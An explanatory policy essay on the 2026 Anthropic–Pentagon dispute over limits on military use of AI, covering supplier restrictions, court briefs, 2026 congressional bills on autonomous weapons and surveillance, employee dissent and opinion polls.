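Suppose a command wants a frontier model to choose targets for armed drones over an enemy port, with nobody approving each attack. Military lawyers consider the plan lawful, and the deputy secretary of defense waives the senior review because of an urgent military need. The developer's tests suggest that the model sometimes mistakes ambulances for army trucks in heavy smoke, but nobody knows how often this would happen in the port.

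If the error rate were known to be high, the attack would probably be illegal, because the law of war requires commanders to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. If the rate were moderate or uncertain, the decision would depend more on judgment. According to the first position, the developer should report its results and let the Pentagon decide.

That seems reasonable if the Pentagon takes the results seriously, but there is some reason to doubt that it would. Hegseth wrote in his January memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The Pentagon also proposed cutting its operational testing office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

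Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that voters choose leaders to accept risk in war. Keeping the drones on the ground could also lead to deaths, and the developer wouldn't have to answer for them. This is a strong argument for letting the Pentagon decide whether to fly the drones, but a weaker one for requiring the developer to help. A surgeon can accept a hospital's authority over which operations it offers and still refuse to perform one that seems likely to kill the patient.

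To the Pentagon, a supplier that objects once its model is in use is roughly like a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation. A developer can meet much of that concern by stating its limits before the sale and promising not to withdraw the model suddenly.

### Suppliers may refuse what their product cannot do safely

Anthropic's case starts from its knowledge of how Claude fails. The Pentagon has its own testers and could reasonably ask why a company's judgment should prevail over theirs. One answer is that the Pentagon still hasn't finished its standard assessment for AI models. Basumallik and colleagues report that last year's defense authorization act gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop the assessment and until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. The definition of a major system excludes those with fewer than 500 users a year, which could include a system that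 a small team uses to choose targets.

Safety concerns explain only the ban on autonomous weapons. The ban on mass surveillance rests on Anthropic's values and its belief that the law lags behind the technology. A supplier with different values could make the same kind of argument. If a company's owners opposed defending Taiwan, for example, they could forbid the Pentagon from using their model to plan for it.

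Anthropic could answer that the Pentagon should learn of such a restriction before signing and, if it objects, buy from another supplier, but this only works if there is one. Anthropic's two restrictions were there from the start, but for a time Claude was, by some accounts, the only frontier model on classified networks. A sole supplier has more power over the government than one of several competitors, whatever its contract terms.

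Amodei acknowledged in February that it was "the Department's prerogative" to choose contractors that shared its vision. His offer to keep Claude available during a move to another provider addresses much of Thayer's worry about sudden withdrawal. But Anthropic would have kept its two restrictions during the transition, so the Pentagon could not have used Claude for every lawful purpose.

### Limits in other defense contracts

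Anthropic's position would be stronger if other defense suppliers also told the military how it may use their products. Those suppliers set limits, but most are of a different kind.

An aircraft manufacturer specifies a maximum load, and exceeding it may damage the aircraft or void a warranty. In an emergency, a commander can still overload the aircraft and take responsibility for the result. Anthropic's reliability argument resembles the manufacturer's warning, but its contract bans the uses it warns about.

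Software licenses contain bans, usually on copying the program, altering it or sharing it with too many users. Under its purchasing rules, the Pentagon generally accepts the license that a commercial product's other customers get, unless that license conflicts with federal procurement law or fails to meet the military's needs. The same usage policy could therefore be acceptable in one purchase and unacceptable in another. When a policy is unacceptable, the Pentagon has a good reason to negotiate or buy elsewhere.

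Contractors also limit who may change a product. Trope (2026), in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, explains that the Pentagon needs intellectual property rights from its contractors before it can modify and upgrade military AI systems, with or without their help. The Pentagon has written a detailed guide for the officials who negotiate for those rights. If the two sides disagree, the Pentagon usually pays more, accepts a narrower license or chooses a different supplier.

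Limits on the purpose of a military operation are much rarer. The closest precedent is probably SpaceX's restriction on the use of Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Ukraine. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit the Ukrainian military's ability to control drones with Starlink. But Ukraine was a foreign customer, and the Pentagon later began buying Starlink service for Ukraine under its own contract.

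Subscriptions raise a similar worry about control. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes fears that companies could own parts of the planned Golden Dome missile shield, license them to the Pentagon, and then restrict them or shut them off. Lawmakers responded in the annual defense bill by treating the function as "inherently governmental", meaning only federal employees or the armed forces may perform it. The article notes that the bill did not address the same business model in surveillance and targeting software such as Maven.

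The comparison with aircraft manufacturers gives good support to a supplier that warns about unsafe uses, sells a limited license and accepts that it may lose the sale, but less to one that forbids a lawful use on moral grounds. Unlike an aircraft, however, a general-purpose model can do thousands of things that its developer never designed or tested it for, so the developer has more reason than an aircraft manufacturer to say which uses it excludes.

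### What Anthropic's supporters told the courts

By late April, outside groups had filed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The signers included 149 former judges, former service secretaries, Catholic theologians, the Cato Institute, a taxpayers' group and former defense secretary Leon Panetta. Newsday (2026) reported that Microsoft and 22 former high-ranking military officials had also taken Anthropic's side in the California case.

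People could support Anthropic in court without supporting its limits. The former judges argued that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude. TechNet and three other trade associations objected that the Pentagon had turned a dispute over commercial terms into a finding about national security. Neither argument depends on a developer being the right judge of surveillance or weapons, so the briefs are better evidence of opposition to the punishment than of acceptance of Anthropic's authority to set the rules.

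The trade associations also warned that technology companies would reconsider whether government work was worth the risk. Their members include many of the companies that sell to the Pentagon, so they had an interest in the outcome. The largest companies have not obviously been deterred, since eight signed agreements for classified networks in May. Smaller suppliers may have decided against government work without announcing it.

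### Congress should write the rules

Supporters of legislation object to leaving the limits to a contract, whichever side drafts it. Contracts are often secret, and OpenAI has published only eight sentences of its contract. The parties can also renegotiate a contract, as Anthropic did when it gave up most of its restrictions. If an agency bought a protester's location data and analyzed it with Claude, the protester could not sue under Anthropic's usage policy.

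The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes leaving Americans' privacy to either executives or Pentagon officials. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published by the Center for American Progress in October 2026, calls for "robust guardrails" in the 2027 defense authorization bill. Sen. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said at a hearing that there was "really no law" and added, "That's not your fault. That's on us," according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*.

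The Pentagon replied to Slotkin, as it had to Anthropic, that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that it did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement. A ban should therefore change little for the Pentagon. But a statute that didn't define surveillance would not settle the dispute over purchased data.

Secrecy would also make a statute hard to enforce in court, but inspectors general, congressional committees and whistleblowers could use it without waiting for a lawsuit. A statute would also restrict uses under the Pentagon's existing contracts, because a term that permits all lawful uses no longer covers a use once Congress makes it illegal.

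Legislation fits well with the argument that elected government should decide. Officials who object to a company overruling them have much weaker grounds for objecting to limits set by Congress, although a president may argue that some of those limits interfere with the powers of the commander in chief.

Congress's slowness is a more serious problem. Developers release new models several times a year, and a rule written for one may be too strict or too weak for the next. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit them.

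### The bills of 2026

Slotkin introduced her bill in March, and several other Democratic senators followed in June. The table compares three of their bills with the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense authorization bill. It draws on the Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), the Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026) and press reports.

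| Proposal | Surveillance | Weapons | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin, March) | Bans domestic mass surveillance with AI | Requires human judgment and supervision for lethal autonomous strikes; bans AI nuclear launch | Introduced as a separate bill |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand, June 2) | Bans mass domestic surveillance with AI | Bans offensive fully autonomous weapons; bans AI for nuclear targeting or launch | Introduced without cosponsors |
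| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons and Reed, June 8) | Bans mass domestic surveillance of Americans with AI | Requires that operators can monitor and switch off autonomous systems; bans AI nuclear decisions | Became the basis of the Senate committee's draft |
| Senate committee's defense bill (June) | Bans monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people in the US with AI, as reported | Requires human judgment and "ultimate human responsibility"; bans AI nuclear launch | Approved in committee, 18–9 |

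Responsible Statecraft reports that Slotkin's ban on spying covers AI surveillance of people or groups in the United States without a legal reason. The ban may therefore not cover purchased data if the government's lawyers consider it legal to use. The article also quotes González, a critic of the Pentagon, who called it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. Most of what the military does with Claude or ChatGPT would remain legal under any of these bills.

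*New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (Defense One, 2026) reported that Gillibrand planned to offer parts of her bill as amendments to the defense bill. Senators Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff concentrated on weapons. Kelly's bill, *To establish requirements for human judgment in the use of force* (U.S. Senate, 2026), supplied substantial parts of the committee draft. Schiff proposed design and safety requirements in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

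The Senate draft is stricter than Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's existing policy on autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require that operators be able to supervise a system and intervene, and that the system record the data and logic it used to select targets. These records would help investigators determine whether an officer had really reviewed an AI system's proposals. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. But the draft would direct the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons, so it would not enact Anthropic's ban.

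Press accounts differ on how strict the bill's surveillance language is. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the US. Taken literally, this would prevent a counterintelligence officer from using a model to investigate one suspected spy, so the bill presumably allows some exceptions. The Arms Control Association considers the bill's language less specific than that of the competing Democratic proposals.

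The House committee's draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, require it to identify the commanders responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping the use of force, and extend the policy to decision support software. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* criticized the House draft for not strengthening the requirements for human control. These descriptions are compatible because the House draft would preserve "existing" human responsibility.

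Lawmakers have been less willing to protect suppliers that set their own limits. Coons criticized the Pentagon for threatening companies "when they balk at demands to perform illegal acts". He missed the difficult part of the dispute, which is that Anthropic was refusing uses that might well be legal. The provisions his office listed would restrict the Pentagon, but none would protect a supplier whose terms are stricter than the law. An amendment responding to the dispute failed in a House committee. Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* quotes a supporter saying Anthropic wanted "reasonable guardrails" and another member saying Congress had not yet "figured out what to do on artificial intelligence as a body".

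None of the 2026 proposals had become law by early December. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a vote to begin debate on the Senate bill failed on July 14, with 50 senators in favor and 46 against. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had passed only in committee. The apparent compromise text, the U.S. House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. Negotiators may have changed or dropped any of the provisions above, and the bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

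The 2026 defense act, already in force, mostly requires plans and reports. By January 31, 2027, a committee of senior officials must send Congress a strategy that includes guardrails to preserve human decision-making and prevent misuse of advanced AI. Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign of the committee by the end of June, although it was due to be created by April 1. One provision does mention vendors. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that nothing in section 6603 authorizes intelligence officials to make a vendor alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". This gives a vendor little protection if an agency asks for a model that refuses fewer requests.

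### Developers should stay out

Some critics think supplying a military with frontier AI is unacceptable under any set of limits. Every brief the appeals court accepted sided with either Anthropic or the government, so none supported this position. It has come mostly from employees, academics and members of the public.

The argument's premise is that a developer cannot see or control how the military uses its model. A developer might respond by demanding better access, as OpenAI says it has done. Critics can reply that the military will always withhold something from outsiders in wartime, and that no third party has been able to check OpenAI's arrangement.

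The critics also argue that a few prominent restrictions make all the permitted uses look responsible. Amodei estimated that Anthropic's two red lines left nearly all of the military's uses unaffected. But the number of uses affected is a poor measure of a restriction's importance. Banning one program that profiles millions of people could prevent more harm than banning a hundred routine tasks.

If a developer declines to work with the military, the military can turn to a less cautious one. An Anthropic employee made a version of this argument in 2024, when the company was defending its partnership with Palantir. The events of 2026 partly support the argument, because OpenAI and others quickly took over Anthropic's work. But they also count against it, because Anthropic's two restrictions ended when the company left, having lasted only as long as the Pentagon was willing to accept them.

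Still, the limits did more than improve Anthropic's image. If the company had never supplied the Pentagon, there would have been no contract to fight over, and Congress might have paid less attention to military AI. This defense works only because Anthropic kept the restrictions when keeping them became expensive. A developer that would drop them under pressure is much easier to accuse of having them for show.

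### Dissent at Google and OpenAI

More than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic's lawsuit in a March brief, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). They later also backed it in the appeals court, in their personal capacities. They were helping a competitor just after OpenAI took a Pentagon contract that Anthropic would not sign. But supporting the lawsuit did not commit them to opposing military work or their employers' contracts.

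In 2026, nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing their company's classified deal, but it did not stop the deal. In 2018, Google had let its Project Maven contract lapse after several thousand employees protested. The 2026 letter had fewer signatures, and competitors had already accepted similar terms, so management may have thought that refusing would achieve little.

OpenAI's staff were divided as well. Some supported Anthropic in court, while one researcher publicly defended OpenAI's contract. These views don't show what most employees thought, because people who sign letters or write public posts are not a random sample.

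### Opinion polls

Most polls found more support for limits than for unrestricted military access, but the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,976 adults conducted on February 25, two days before the Pentagon announced its designation. Asked to weigh the companies' right to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons against the military's need for full access, 53% of respondents favored the companies and 29% the military.

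In a memo on the same poll, ITIF (2026) reports that 65% of Republicans would let companies limit the use of their AI even if the government wanted to use it differently. Republican support fell to 43% when the question mentioned full access for the military. Among Democrats, support fell from 73% to 58%.

Morning Consult (2026) asked 2,200 adults on March 6–8 whether the military should have safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for "fully autonomous weapons with no human oversight". Sixty-six percent said yes, 18% said no and 16% were unsure. The question combined two uses and did not ask who should set the safeguards, so someone who wanted the Pentagon or Congress to decide could also answer yes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that commissioned the poll, published the results under a title that gives a higher figure, *Three Quarters of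 Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The group's vice president of policy had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation.

Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12. A plurality thought AI companies should be able to limit military use of their technology, and nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth.

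Many Americans also oppose the weapons themselves. Gallup found in 2025 that 48% opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for use in conflicts with other countries. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (May 2026) described Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response, then asked people what they thought about AI in war. Many praised Anthropic, and some opposed any use of AI in war. Telling respondents about the refusal first probably encouraged the praise.

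In a poll by Demand Progress, which campaigns against government purchases of personal data, some 37% of voters wanted Congress to renew the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act only with restrictions on those purchases. Another 37% did not want it renewed at all.
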